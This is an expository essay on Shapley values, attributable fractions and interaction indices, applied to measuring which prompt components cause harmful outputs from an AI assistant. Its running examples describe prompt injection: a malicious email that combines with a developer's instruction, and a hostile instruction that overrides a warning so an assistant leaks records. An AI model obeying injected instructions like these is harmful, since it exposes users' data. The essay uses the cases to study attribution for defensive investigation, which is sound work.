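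Equal splitting assumes that nothing outside the value function should affect the division. In the mailbox with joint causes, exchanging the labels "instruction" and "email" leaves all four harm rates unchanged, so symmetry requires equal shares. The rates do not reflect the stranger's malice or the fact that the developer wrote the instruction months earlier. Someone who thinks either fact should count has to add a weight for it.

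### Rules that split the terms differently

In health research, Price and MacNicoll (2015), in *Multiple Interacting Risk Factors*, found that for relative or attributable risk, the allocation from game theory is the same as giving every interaction equal weights. They conclude that the real problem is choosing meaningful weights, and they also consider weights proportional to the risk from each factor alone.

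In the asbestos study, the interaction term is 431.9 deaths per 100,000 man-years. If we divide it equally, smoking accounts for 54% of all deaths among men with both exposures and asbestos for 44%. If we divide it in proportion to the excess death rates from smoking alone (111.3) and asbestos alone (47.1), the shares are 69% and 29%. Both divisions add up to the same total. The proportional rule cannot be applied to the idealised joint causes, because neither the instruction nor the email has any effect alone.

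The Banzhaf value instead weights all contexts equally, averaging a component's effect over every subset of the other components. With two components, it equals the Shapley value. With more, it gives each member of an interaction term d(S) / 2^(|S| − 1), so three joint causes receive a quarter of the harm each and a quarter goes unassigned. The three forged documents receive half each, which adds up to 1.5 times the harm.

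The Banzhaf value gives up efficiency, but merging two components into one does not change their combined value. If we treat two of the three joint causes as a single component, its Banzhaf value is one half, the sum of the two separate quarters. Its Shapley value is also one half, but the two separate Shapley values were a third each and added up to two thirds. Zheng and colleagues call such mismatches conflicts of attribution and show that they come from interactions that involve only some of a group's members.

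Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, object to equal splitting for features that can change gradually. They divide each feature's change into small steps, treat every step as a player, calculate the steps' Shapley values and add them up by feature. In one example, the output contains the product x₁ × x₂², and both variables move from 0 to 1, so the interaction term is 1. As the steps become finer, x₁'s share approaches 1/3 and x₂'s approaches 2/3, whereas the ordinary Shapley value gives each variable 1/2.

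Belahcen and Mussard also apply Aumann-SHAP to a loan applicant who opens a checking account and clears a poor credit history. The interaction between the two changes raises the applicant's score by 0.132. Equal splitting gives 0.066 to each change, while Aumann-SHAP gives 0.114 to the account and 0.018 to the credit history. They argue that the account should get more because it enables the interaction. Their method changed the ranking of features in 17 of 138 loan cases.

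The formula gives x₂ the larger share, even though x₂² has reached only a quarter of its final value halfway along the path, when x₁ has reached half. A feature that enables the interaction after a small move would receive less than half. The formula therefore does not support the description of the method as detecting features that enable an interaction early.

The dispute mostly disappears for prompts. If a component is either in the prompt or out of it, there is only one step, and Belahcen and Mussard prove that their method then splits the interaction equally. Gradually raising the probability of including each component does not change this, because the interaction grows with the product of the two probabilities, which treats both components alike. To get unequal shares from this method, an analyst needs meaningful partial versions of a component, such as weaker and stronger wordings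 of an instruction.

### How epidemiologists reached the same formula

Eide and Gefeller proposed sequential and average attributable fractions in 1995. A sequential attributable fraction is the additional share of cases prevented by removing a risk factor after other factors have been removed. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* recounts a Norwegian example in which smoking accounts for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and workplace dust together account for 51.2%. If smoking is removed first, the sequential fraction for dust is 10.0%.

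The average attributable fraction is the mean of a factor's sequential fractions over all removal orders. Reversing every removal order gives every order of addition, so the average attributable fraction equals the factor's Shapley value divided by the disease rate. Two years later, Land and Gefeller made the connection to game theory explicit in a study of heart attacks. *Uncertainty of the Shapley Value* (Kargin, 2003) reports that they attributed 77% of cases to four factors: 41% to abnormal LDL cholesterol, 21% to smoking and about 8% to each of two other kinds of cholesterol.

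Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating average attributable fractions with confidence intervals*, recalculated the Norwegian figures from 4,270 residents, adding whether people lived in a town. They attributed 35.0% to smoking, 12.7% to town or country residence and 12.5% to exposure at work, or 60.2% in total. They conclude that any campaign against chronic cough should prioritize smoking. The 95% confidence interval for smoking runs from 25% to 45%, so its lead over the other two is secure.

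Averaging makes a larger difference when many factors overlap. Rückinger, von Kries and Toschke (2009), in *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys*, studied seven risk factors for heart disease in 2,217 Americans aged 40 or over. The simplest attributable fractions added up to 260%, partly because they weren't adjusted for the other risk factors. One set of adjusted fractions still added up to 203%, although by the same method, removing all seven factors together would prevent only 92% of cases. The average fractions added up to 90%. Being 60 or older accounted for 54% of cases when it was removed first, 13% when it was removed last and 31% on average.

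Rückinger and colleagues call the average fractions the most plausible, and count it as an advantage that they cannot add up to more than 100%. That will not persuade epidemiologists who expect fractions to overlap. Rückinger and colleagues could find only 20 articles that had applied the method by September 2008, and they attributed its slow uptake to a lack of software.

Eide (2008), in *Attributable fractions used for partitioning risk and evaluating disease prevention*, says that dividing the total can be used to describe what causes disease, predict the effects of prevention and split legal responsibility among those who caused an exposure. *Approaches to quantify the contribution of multiple anemia risk factors* presents averaging as a remedy when the order of removal seems arbitrary.

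The order is not always arbitrary. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction* follows the causal sequence instead of averaging. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* recommends sequential fractions when health programmes will be introduced one after another. Ferguson and colleagues accept that if only one removal order were possible, its sequential fractions would be correct, and they suggest giving more weight to plausible orders. Similarly, one standard method in finance credits the choice of countries or sectors before the choice of stocks because managers often decide in that order. As a result, the whole interaction is credited to the choice of stocks.

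Risk factors can also cause each other. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell, 2020) points out that a better diet lowers blood pressure, so removing a bad diet changes how much high blood pressure is left to remove. The paper models these links explicitly in a study of stroke. The same issue arises when an instruction tells an assistant to search a mailbox and the search brings a malicious email into the prompt. An experimenter who deletes the instruction but leaves the email in place misses the effect the instruction had by bringing in the email.

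### From model features to prompts

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, when other machine-learning researchers were already treating a model's input features as players in a cooperative game. They showed that several existing attribution methods had the same additive form, and that only Shapley values met a short list of conditions for attributions of that form. SHAP typically compares one prediction with the average prediction over background data, so a feature's SHAP value is its contribution to the difference.

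TokenSHAP, which Goldshmidt and Horovicz published in 2024, applied the approach to language model prompts. It leaves out different sets of tokens, generates a response to each shortened prompt and measures how closely that response resembles the response to the full prompt. A token can therefore score highly for changing an answer's wording, even if the answer is equally harmful without it. Someone investigating harm would have to replace the similarity measure with a harm rate. In 2025, Naudot and colleagues' llmSHAP extended Shapley attribution to larger prompt components.

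Defenders value having a common scale, since the same averaging rule gives an instruction, an email and a retrieved document values in units of the harm rate. Because the rule is additive, an investigator can also average a component's values over 100 prompts with the same components to get its value for the average harm rate. Removal scores can be averaged in this way too, but they need not add up to the rise in harm.

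An exact division requires a run for every subset of components, and 25 components have more than 33 million subsets, so analysts sample random orders instead. Ferguson and colleagues did this for a simulated disease with 25 genetic risk factors. A thousand orders took about two minutes on a desktop computer, and the errors were generally below 0.001. They estimated that the exact calculation would take more than three years. Their fitted statistical model could predict the disease rate for any combination almost instantly, but with a language model, a thousand random orders of 25 components would require about 20,000 different prompts, each with its own batch of outputs.

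### Equal shares for opposite situations

Under the rule, the investigator reports one half for each cause in both mailboxes, so a reader cannot tell from those numbers whether deleting one cause is enough to prevent the harm. Deleting either cause prevents all the harm if the two are joint and none of it if they are redundant.

Defenders can reply that the shares describe how to divide the total, and that an investigator who wants to know what deleting a component would do should look at its removal score. Calculating the shares also produces that score, along with the component's effect in every other context, so the investigator can publish these as well as the average.

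Kargin proposes publishing the variance of those effects beside the Shapley value. With two components, the standard deviation is half the size of the interaction term, so it is zero when the components do not interact. But it is 0.5 in both mailboxes, because squaring removes the sign that distinguishes joint from redundant causes. Kargin also mistakenly uses these standard deviations to test whether the heart-attack shares are statistically significant. They measure how much a factor's effect depends on the other factors, so studying more patients would not shrink them.

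Zheng and colleagues distinguish joint causes from redundant ones by allowing two kinds of interaction. An AND interaction takes effect only when all its members are present, and an OR interaction takes effect when any of them is. The joint causes then form one AND interaction of size 1, and the redundant causes form one OR interaction of size 1. The Shapley value splits both equally, but the investigator can report which kind it was. Other descriptions can fit the same harm rates. For example, two separate effects of 1 and an AND interaction of −1 fit the redundant causes equally well. Zheng and colleagues choose the description whose interactions have the smallest total size.

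A simpler remedy for two components is to print the removal score next to the Shapley value. The removal score minus the Shapley value is half the interaction term, so a positive difference indicates joint causes and a negative one indicates redundant causes. With three or more components, the difference mixes several interaction terms and can be misleading. For each forged document, the difference is −1/3, which suggests redundancy, even though any two of the documents are joint causes when the third is absent.

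## The case against Shapley shares

Most criticism of Shapley shares comes from research on models that make predictions from tables of data, such as a lender's model that scores applicants by income, debts and age. The critics accept Shapley's theorem, but they doubt that people can learn what they want to know about the model from a share of its prediction. The theorem also leaves a large choice to the analyst, who must pick the value function. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, states the theorem for a value function already chosen, and the axioms give no rule for choosing one.

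### Filling in a missing feature

A lender's model cannot score an applicant whose income is blank, so an analyst who wants to remove income must replace it with something. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) compares the two usual ways of doing this and finds faults in both.

The analyst can fill in missing features with values typical of people who match the applicant on the remaining ones. This can give a share to a feature that the model never uses. If a model uses neighbourhood but not race, race still receives a share, because knowing an applicant's race changes which neighbourhoods are likely. Some researchers want this because it exposes stand-ins for sensitive features, while others consider it a paradox. The analyst also has to estimate how the missing features vary with every possible set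 of remaining ones.

Alternatively, the analyst can draw the missing values without regard to the rest of the application. Features the model doesn't use then receive no share, but some of the resulting applicants could not exist. In one example from Kumar and colleagues, one feature always equals the product of two others. Changing it independently creates inputs that break this rule, and the model has learned little about such inputs. Kumar and colleagues also describe models that Slack and others built in 2020 to exploit this weakness. These models discriminated on realistic data but behaved differently on the artificial inputs, so the explanations looked fair.

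Most of this trouble does not arise with prompts. An investigator can delete an email, run the model and measure the harm rate without guessing what the email might have said instead. A component that has no effect on the model's output in any combination gets a share of zero. Some deletions still leave odd prompts, such as one with a reply to a message that is no longer there.

Another objection from Kumar and colleagues applies here in full. They start with a model of two features, A and B, and add a third, C, that always equals B. The predictions stay the same, but the shares of both A and B change. If B is a sensitive feature and C is a harmless-looking copy of it, two fairness audits of what is effectively the same model can disagree.

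The same thing happens in the mailbox with joint causes, where the developer's instruction and the stranger's email each received one half. Suppose the stranger sends the email twice. The harm now requires the instruction and at least one copy. The instruction comes before both copies in a third of the orders and completes the combination in the rest, so its share rises to 2/3. Each copy gets 1/6. With k copies, the emails' combined share is 1/(k + 1), so a stranger who sent nine copies would reduce it to a tenth without changing the harm rate.

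An analyst can prevent this by counting all the copies as one component, but has to decide when two emails are similar enough to count as copies. In 2019, Frye and colleagues instead proposed averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If B is known to determine C, C then receives nothing and the other shares stay the same. Kumar and colleagues object that the shares now depend on how much the analyst knows about the causes. Restricting the orders also wouldn't help with the mailbox, since neither copy of the email causes the other.

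### Shares and the questions people ask

People usually explain an event by contrasting it with something that did not happen. They ask why the bank refused the loan rather than granting it. SHAP contrasts a prediction with the average prediction, but Kumar and colleagues point out that there may be no possible applicant who would get the average. A Shapley value also averages over many contrasts, one for each set of features that could already be in place, and people care about some of these contrasts far more than others.

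Kumar and colleagues give the example of a species of beetle that grows long wings if it lives at certain temperatures and has at least one of two mutations. In a beetle with both mutations, the temperature was necessary for the long wings, but neither mutation was. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that people prefer the necessary cause as an explanation. Kumar and colleagues think Shapley shares conflict with this preference because they divide the outcome among all three causes.

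The conflict is milder than they suggest, because Shapley shares also rank the necessary cause first. The beetle has the same structure as the mailbox with two copies of the email, so temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6. But the removal scores, 1 for temperature and 0 for each mutation, are much closer to the explanation Lipton had in mind.

Shares can also mislead someone who wants to change the outcome. Kumar and colleagues describe a model that gives a person with input x the score 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the population. The average score is 0 and someone with x = 1 scores 2, so the Shapley value of x for that person is 2. Any change to x would lower this person's score, because 2 is the highest possible, yet the positive Shapley value may look like a reason to raise x further.

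Their strongest mathematical objection is to how Shapley shares treat models that multiply features together. If the features are independent and average zero, the value function is zero until every feature is present, and each of the d features gets 1/d of the prediction. The shares are equal even if one feature is a thousand times larger than another. The method that Belahcen and Mussard proposed in 2026 for features that change gradually does not help, because it also splits a plain product equally. The objection is somewhat weaker for prompts, because an instruction that is either present or absent has no size for the shares to reflect.

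In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) question the requirement that shares be additive, because they see no reason to expect importance to add up when features interact. They also ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) repeats the complaint that the size of a Shapley value doesn't correspond to any tangible property of the model.

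For a prompt component, a Shapley value of 0.4 means that adding it would raise the harm rate by 0.4 on average if the components arrived in random order. This quantity is well defined, and anyone with enough computing time can measure it. But nobody assembles prompts in random order, so it is hard to think of a decision that depends on this number, unless someone has adopted it as a rule for sharing a cost.

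Some evidence suggests that users misread the scores. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and others, who observed and surveyed data scientists using tools that included SHAP. Many misunderstood what the output represented, yet used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. In a 2019 experiment, Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct. Better reporting may reduce misreading, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* offers a reporting checklist.

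### Choosing which features to keep

Analysts also use Shapley values to decide which features a model should keep. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) use toy games in *Shapley values for feature selection* to show how the axioms can work against this goal.

One of their games involves a taxi and gives shares of 1, 3 and 6. These shares arise, for example, if three passengers would pay 3, 7 and 10 alone and a shared ride costs as much as its longest trip. This is a sensible way to split the fare, because all three passengers use the first stretch, two use the next, and one uses the last. Now suppose the numbers describe how much three features improve a prediction. The third feature alone provides the full improvement of 10, so an analyst could drop the other two without making the prediction worse, even though their shares add up to 4 of the 10 points.

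Defenders can reply that choosing a set is a different task from dividing a total. *Explaining by Removing* shows that methods that select a best subset satisfy versions of symmetry and the null player condition, but apparently nothing like efficiency or additivity. These weaker conditions do not single out one method. Fryer and colleagues stress that the choice of game determines whether a Shapley value is relevant to the task. SAGE, a Shapley method that divides up a model's predictive performance, often selected features well in their simulations.

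The objection applies directly to a developer who uses Shapley values to decide what to delete. In the earlier prompt with two redundant malicious emails and a careless instruction, each email has a higher value than the instruction, and a developer who can delete both emails should do so. But a developer who can delete only one input should delete the instruction, because deleting a single email achieves nothing.

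### Shares for irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that even exactly calculated Shapley values can credit features that play no part in a prediction. They count a feature as irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal sufficient set, the counterpart of Rothman's sufficient cause. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if removing any feature would lose that guarantee.

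One example is a classifier with three binary features and a binary output. The output copies feature 2 when feature 1 is 1, and copies feature 3 when feature 1 is 0. For the input (1, 0, 1), the output copies feature 2, so it is 0. Fixing features 1 and 2 guarantees this output, and no other minimal set of features does, so feature 3 is irrelevant.

To calculate the Shapley values, Huang and Marques-Silva use the average output over all inputs that agree with (1, 0, 1) on the fixed features:

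| Features fixed | Average output | Is an output of 0 guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | no |
| 1 | 1/2 | no |
| 2 | 1/4 | no |
| 3 | 3/4 | no |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | yes |
| 1 and 3 | 1/2 | no |
| 2 and 3 | 1/2 | no |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | yes |

The sums below use the Shapley weights for three components. Their terms stand for coming first, coming after only the lower-numbered of the other features, coming after only the higher-numbered one, and coming last:

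feature 1: ⅓ × 0 + ⅙ × (−¼) + ⅙ × (−¼) + ⅓ × (−½) = −1/4

feature 2: ⅓ × (−¼) + ⅙ × (−½) + ⅙ × (−¼) + ⅓ × (−½) = −3/8

feature 3: ⅓ × ¼ + ⅙ × 0 + ⅙ × ¼ + ⅓ × 0 = 1/8

The three values add up to −1/2, which is the output of 0 minus the average output of 1/2. Feature 3 gets 1/8 although the classifier does not use it for this input.

The irrelevant feature in this example at least has the smallest value, but *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) describes a classifier in which an irrelevant feature has the largest. The classifier has four features and outputs 1 for only three of the 16 possible inputs, those in which feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other features is 1. When all four features are 0, the output is 0. Changing feature 2, 3 or 4 alone would change the output to 1, but changing feature 1 alone would have no effect. Yet feature 1 gets a Shapley value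 of 0.17, while each of the others gets −0.12. Feature 1's value is large because it is 0 in every input with an output of 1, so fixing feature 1 at 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8.

The same researchers then checked all 65,534 functions of this kind with four features, leaving out the two that always give the same output. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature had a larger value, ignoring the sign, than a relevant one for at least one input. This figure makes the problem sound more common than it is, because each function has 16 inputs and one is enough for the function to count. By their counts, the problem occurred for about 10% of all combinations of function and input, and an irrelevant feature had the largest value of all in 0.16%. We may also learn little about trained models from random functions. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends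 the examples to models that predict numbers.

None of this violates the null player axiom, because feature 3 changes the value function. Fixing that feature at 1 raises the average output from 1/2 to 3/4, because the classifier copies feature 3 for half of all inputs. A defender can therefore say that the Shapley value and relevance measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) anticipates this reply and questions whether any meaning attached to such values could keep them from misleading people. That goes too far, since the values describe how the classifier behaves on average across other inputs. But they can easily mislead someone who asks why this input produced this output.

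The examples depend on components that raise harm in some contexts and reduce it in others. Suppose instead that adding a component never reduces harm, every rate for a prompt is zero or one, and the full prompt is harmful. If adding a component raises the rate from 0 to 1, the components now present include a minimal sufficient set. The new component must belong to that set, because otherwise the harm would have occurred without it. An irrelevant component belongs to no minimal sufficient set, so it never changes the rate and its Shapley value is zero.

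Warnings break this condition. Suppose an assistant leaks records by default, a warning stops it, and a hostile instruction overrides the warning:

| Components present | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| neither | 1 |
| warning only | 0 |
| hostile instruction only | 1 |
| both | 1 |

The instruction guarantees the leak with or without the warning, yet the Shapley values are −1/2 for the warning and 1/2 for the instruction. The −1/2 could help a developer decide whether to keep the warning in future prompts, but an investigator explaining this leak should know that the warning made no difference.

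### Repaired value functions

The critics later came closer to the defenders' position. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) blame the value function, not the averaging, for the misleading results. Their smallest example has two features. The current input, (1, 1), gives an output of 1, and the output stays at 1 as long as the first feature is 1. The average output is 3/4 with nothing fixed, 1 with the first feature fixed, 5/4 with the second fixed and 1 with both fixed. Fixing the first feature before the second raises the average by 1/4, and fixing it after the second lowers the average by 1/4. Its Shapley value is therefore 0, while the irrelevant second feature gets 1/4.

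Their main repair replaces the average output with a yes-or-no question. The value of a set is 1 if fixing its features guarantees an output similar to the actual one, and 0 otherwise. Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature's Shapley value is then zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. Renumbering a classifier's classes also leaves the scores unchanged. The last column of the table gives the new values for the switch example. Features 1 and 2 get 1/2 each, and feature 3 gets 0. In the leak, the hostile instruction gets 1 and the warning gets 0.

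The repair makes the scores harder to compute for some restricted types of classifier. A fast algorithm can calculate the original scores exactly, but calculating the repaired ones is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm is unlikely to exist. Another change, which uses the probability of a similar output, takes less computation. On six small decision trees, the standard SHAP tool ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, and the tool with this change did so for none. However, the change isn't guaranteed to prevent such errors, because for classifiers with only two outputs the modified scores can have the same faults as the original ones.

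*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) had already proposed scores that use only the minimal sufficient sets. Ordinary Shapley values do not fit that scheme because they also depend on sets that are not minimal.

An investigator who has already measured every subset of a prompt's components can apply the main repair without further measurements. But sampled harm rates seldom reach one, so "guarantees" needs a threshold. In the earlier example, the harm rate was 0.02 with neither component, 0.10 with a, 0.05 with b and 0.60 with both. If a rate of at least 0.5 counts as harmful, only the pair is sufficient, and each component gets half. If the threshold is 0.08, a is sufficient alone, so it gets everything and b gets nothing.

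The repair also doesn't solve the main problem in this debate. In the two original mailboxes, the rates were already zeros and ones and no component reduced harm, so the repair doesn't change the function. Each cause still receives one half, whether the causes are joint or redundant.

### Inferring behaviour from a score

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) show that a Shapley value close to zero does not, in general, mean that a feature has no effect. They mention a study in *Nature* of the rules for admitting patients to cancer trials, whose researchers concluded that rules with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on a measure of patients' survival.

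Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over some baseline inputs. If a model just adds up one function per feature, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline input to the actual one.

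Inferring the model's behaviour here means deciding which of two possible patterns the output follows, such as rising or falling, when one feature moves within a small range around its current value and the others stay fixed. The user sees only the scores. A decision rule counts as reliable only if it works for every model the user might face.

The theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously, with some baseline inputs lying outside the small range. It also requires that the class of possible models include models that follow either pattern inside the range and are made of a few straight pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks meet this second requirement.

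Even when a model has only one feature, we can't infer from the feature's score how the output changes near the current input. Suppose two models each output 5 at the feature's current value of 10, and 2 at its baseline value of 0. Completeness requires both scores to be 5 − 2 = 3, even if one model's output rises as the feature passes 10 and the other's falls. More generally, we can construct a model with any combination of score and local pattern by changing its output far from the current input. With many features, we can choose models that respond to only one of them, and linearity reduces the problem to the single-feature case.

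The limit on any decision rule is therefore

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the lowest probability that the rule identifies one pattern, taken over all models with that pattern. Specificity is defined the same way for the other pattern. A coin toss gives 1/2 for each, which already reaches the limit.

A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten neural networks on each. They tested whether the scores could be used to tell which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the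 images.

The theorem is not about dividing a total, so it does not show that Shapley values do this badly. It also does not show that they always mislead, since they reveal a linear model's behaviour exactly. And it does not apply to a user who knows more about the model or can see the values of the separate subsets.

The proof by Bilodeau and colleagues also does not cover a prompt component that is either present or absent. They say it extends to discrete features only if those features can take more than a few values. If a prompt has one component under study, its Shapley value is v(a) − v(none), which is exactly the effect of deleting it.

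With two components, a weaker version of the problem appears. The Shapley value is the midpoint of the removal and addition scores, so

removal score = 2 × Shapley value − addition score

If one of two components has a Shapley value of 0.4, its addition score can be anything from −0.2 to 1, so deleting it from the full prompt could lower the harm rate by as much as 1 or raise it by as much as 0.2. With ten components, the removal score makes up only a tenth of the average, and a Shapley value of 0.4 is compatible with any removal score from −1 to 1. Publishing the other components' shares may narrow the range but does not generally determine the removal score. With two components, the shares and the total determine the difference between v(a) and v(b) but not their sum, which the interaction term depends on.

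### Running the model for a stated task

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first say exactly what they want to know and then run the model on inputs that answer it. They prove that this works for detecting whether a feature affects the output. In the simplest case, the output is zero across a range of width δ if the feature has no effect, and reaches at least ε somewhere in the range if it has one. Suppose we also know that the output cannot change faster than some rate L. An effect of size ε then has to spread over a stretch of the range, and random tests will eventually land on it. With n tests, there are no false alarms, and the probability of detecting a real effect is

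1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

If 2ε / Lδ is 0.1, for example, 22 tests detect the effect with 90% probability. The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of features. For ten pixels of an image, the same reliability requires an estimated total of roughly 20,000 runs.

This advice is easy to follow for prompts, because a deletion is a single edit and there is no range to search. A developer who wants to know whether deleting an email would bring the harm rate below about 1% can delete it and sample 300 outputs. If none is harmful, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 1%. An exact Shapley calculation would need a batch of this size for every subset of the prompt's components, and the developer might still not know from the resulting share whether deleting the email would be enough.

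## The view that interactions should be reported and not divided

Shapley values split the effect of a combination among its members, so a reader who sees only the values can't tell that the components interacted. Some statisticians and machine-learning researchers would instead report the effect of each component alone and the additional effect of each combination.

### One joint effect in three parts

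The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele has developed this approach for pairs of exposures. The rise in risk from having both exposures is the sum of three parts:

v(ab) − v(none) = [v(a) − v(none)] + [v(b) − v(none)] + I

The first two parts are the addition scores, and I is the interaction term. In the 1979 asbestos study, men with both exposures had 590.3 more lung cancer deaths per 100,000 man-years than men with neither. Asbestos alone accounts for 8% of that rise, smoking alone for 19%, and their interaction for 73%. In the prompt with harm rates of 0.02, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.60, component a alone accounts for 14% of the rise, b alone for 5%, and their interaction for 81%.

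Reporting the interaction separately distinguishes the two mailboxes, whereas every Shapley value in both was one half. The joint causes have individual effects of 0 and 0 and an interaction of 1, and the redundant causes have individual effects of 1 and 1 and an interaction of −1.

A developer may also want to know how much harm an instruction causes across many prompts, only some of which contain a malicious email. If the email turns up in a share q of prompts, with or without the instruction, then

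average effect of a = [v(a) − v(none)] + q × I

With the same four rates and q = 0.2, the instruction raises the average harm rate by 0.08 + 0.094 = 0.174. A filter that blocked the email would remove 54% of the instruction's effect.

The instruction might bring the email into the prompt by telling the assistant to search a mailbox. The decomposition then has a third part, which is the effect of the email alone multiplied by the increase in how often it appears. If the email appears in 20% of prompts with the instruction and in none without it, this part is 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006, and the instruction's total effect is 0.18.

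### When rates prove that two causes work together

A positive interaction term describes averages, so it does not by itself show that any single case needed both causes. *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures* (VanderWeele and Richardson, 2012) works out when data can show that two causes belong to the same sufficient cause.

Different sets of sufficient causes can fit the same outcomes. In an example from VanderWeele and Richardson, an outcome occurs if exactly one of b and c is present, or if a, b and c are all present. We could explain the case with all three by a sufficient cause made of a and b, or by one made of a and c. Both explanations predict the right outcome for all eight combinations, so we can't infer from the outcomes that a and b work together. VanderWeele and Richardson therefore speak of a sufficient cause interaction only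 when two causes appear together in some sufficient cause under every explanation that fits.

For two exposures, this means that somebody would fall ill with both but not with just one of them. Such people must exist if

v(ab) > v(a) + v(b)

If everyone who fell ill with both exposures would also have fallen ill with at least one of them alone, the joint rate could not exceed the sum of the two single rates. So if the joint rate does exceed that sum, there must be some people who would fall ill with both exposures but with neither alone.

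The same inequality makes two attributable fractions add up to more than one. The 170% total in the asbestos study is therefore evidence that some of the cancers needed both exposures, provided that the groups are otherwise comparable.

The experimenter decides which components a prompt contains, so comparability is not a concern. At the rates above, 0.60 exceeds 0.10 + 0.05 by 0.45. Therefore, however we match outputs across prompts, at least 45 of every 100 outputs from the full prompt are harmful but would be harmless with either component alone.

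With more causes, the test checks whether the rate with all of them exceeds the sum of the rates with each one missing in turn. An investigator who has calculated removal scores already has these numbers. VanderWeele and Richardson discuss a bladder cancer study of smoking and two gene variants, in which the odds ratio was 6.3 with all three factors and 1.3, 2.6 and 3.4 with one missing. (For a rare disease, odds ratios are close to relative risks.) Because 6.3 is less than the sum of the other three, 7.3, the simple test does not establish a three-way interaction. VanderWeele and Richardson also derive more powerful tests for causes that never prevent the outcome.

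For two such causes, a positive I is enough. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* states this version of the test for exposures that never raise anyone's risk. In the pooled cohort studies of asbestos and smoking, the joint risk was 8.90 times the baseline. This result fails the first test because 8.90 is below 2.72 + 6.42 = 9.14, but it passes the second because the interaction term, 0.76, is positive.

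The extra assumption is risky for prompts, because some components do prevent harm. In the earlier example, an assistant leaks records by default, a warning stops it, and a hostile instruction overrides the warning. The interaction term is 1 − 0 − 1 + 1 = 1, which wrongly suggests that the warning and the instruction are joint causes, even though the leak is certain with the instruction alone. Under the first test, they do not count as joint causes, since 1 is not greater than 0 + 1.

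### Three indices for the same pairs

With many components, nobody can read a separate term for every subset, so machine-learning researchers use interaction indices, which score only small sets, such as single components and pairs. An index has to assign the effects of larger sets to the sets it scores, and the main indices do this differently.

The Shapley interaction index, from Grabisch and Roubens, averages a pair's interaction over all the sets of other components that could already be present:

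index of a and b = sum over all subsets T without a or b of [|T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × [v(T, a, b) − v(T, a) − v(T, b) + v(T)]

Single components keep their ordinary Shapley values. These already add up to the total rise, so adding the scores for pairs usually makes the sum larger or smaller than that total.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) restore the correct total in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*. They liken their index to a Taylor series that stops after a few terms. If the index stops at pairs, each component gets its addition score and the pairs get everything else. The interaction term of any larger set is divided equally among the pairs inside it. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes, an index of this kind that stops at single components is the Shapley value.

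In *Faith-Shap*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) treat the problem as approximation. They seek component and pair scores whose sums come as close as possible to the value of every subset, and require an exact match for the empty set and the full set.

Two cases with three components each show how much the results can differ. In the first, the harm occurs only when all three components are present. In the second, any two of three forged documents are enough to cause it.

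| Index | Joint causes: each component | Joint causes: each pair | Forged documents: each document | Forged documents: each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |

For the joint causes, the first row adds up to 2.5, although the harm rate rose by only 1. Shapley-Taylor scores add up to the correct total but are the same in both cases, so a reader could not tell from them whether two documents were enough. Faith-Shap gives different scores in the two cases, but it gives each joint cause a negative score even though none of them ever prevents harm. It also gives each pair of documents a score of zero, because a pair's interaction is 1 without the third document and −1 with it.

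The complete list of interaction terms has none of these problems. For the joint causes, it contains a single term of 1. For the documents, it contains a term of 1 for each pair and one of −2 for all three together.

Tsai and colleagues explain why no index has won. The four axioms leave only the Shapley value for single components, but when researchers extend them to pairs, many indices satisfy them. Each proposal therefore adds a requirement or drops one:

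| Index | What it gives up | What makes it unique |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | the correct total | a pair's score is one component's score with the other present minus its score with the other absent |
| Shapley-Taylor | any role for context in the smaller scores | a pure interaction among many components gives nothing to sets below the largest size reported |
| Faith-Shap | an exact match for most subsets | the scores are the best approximation of their kind |

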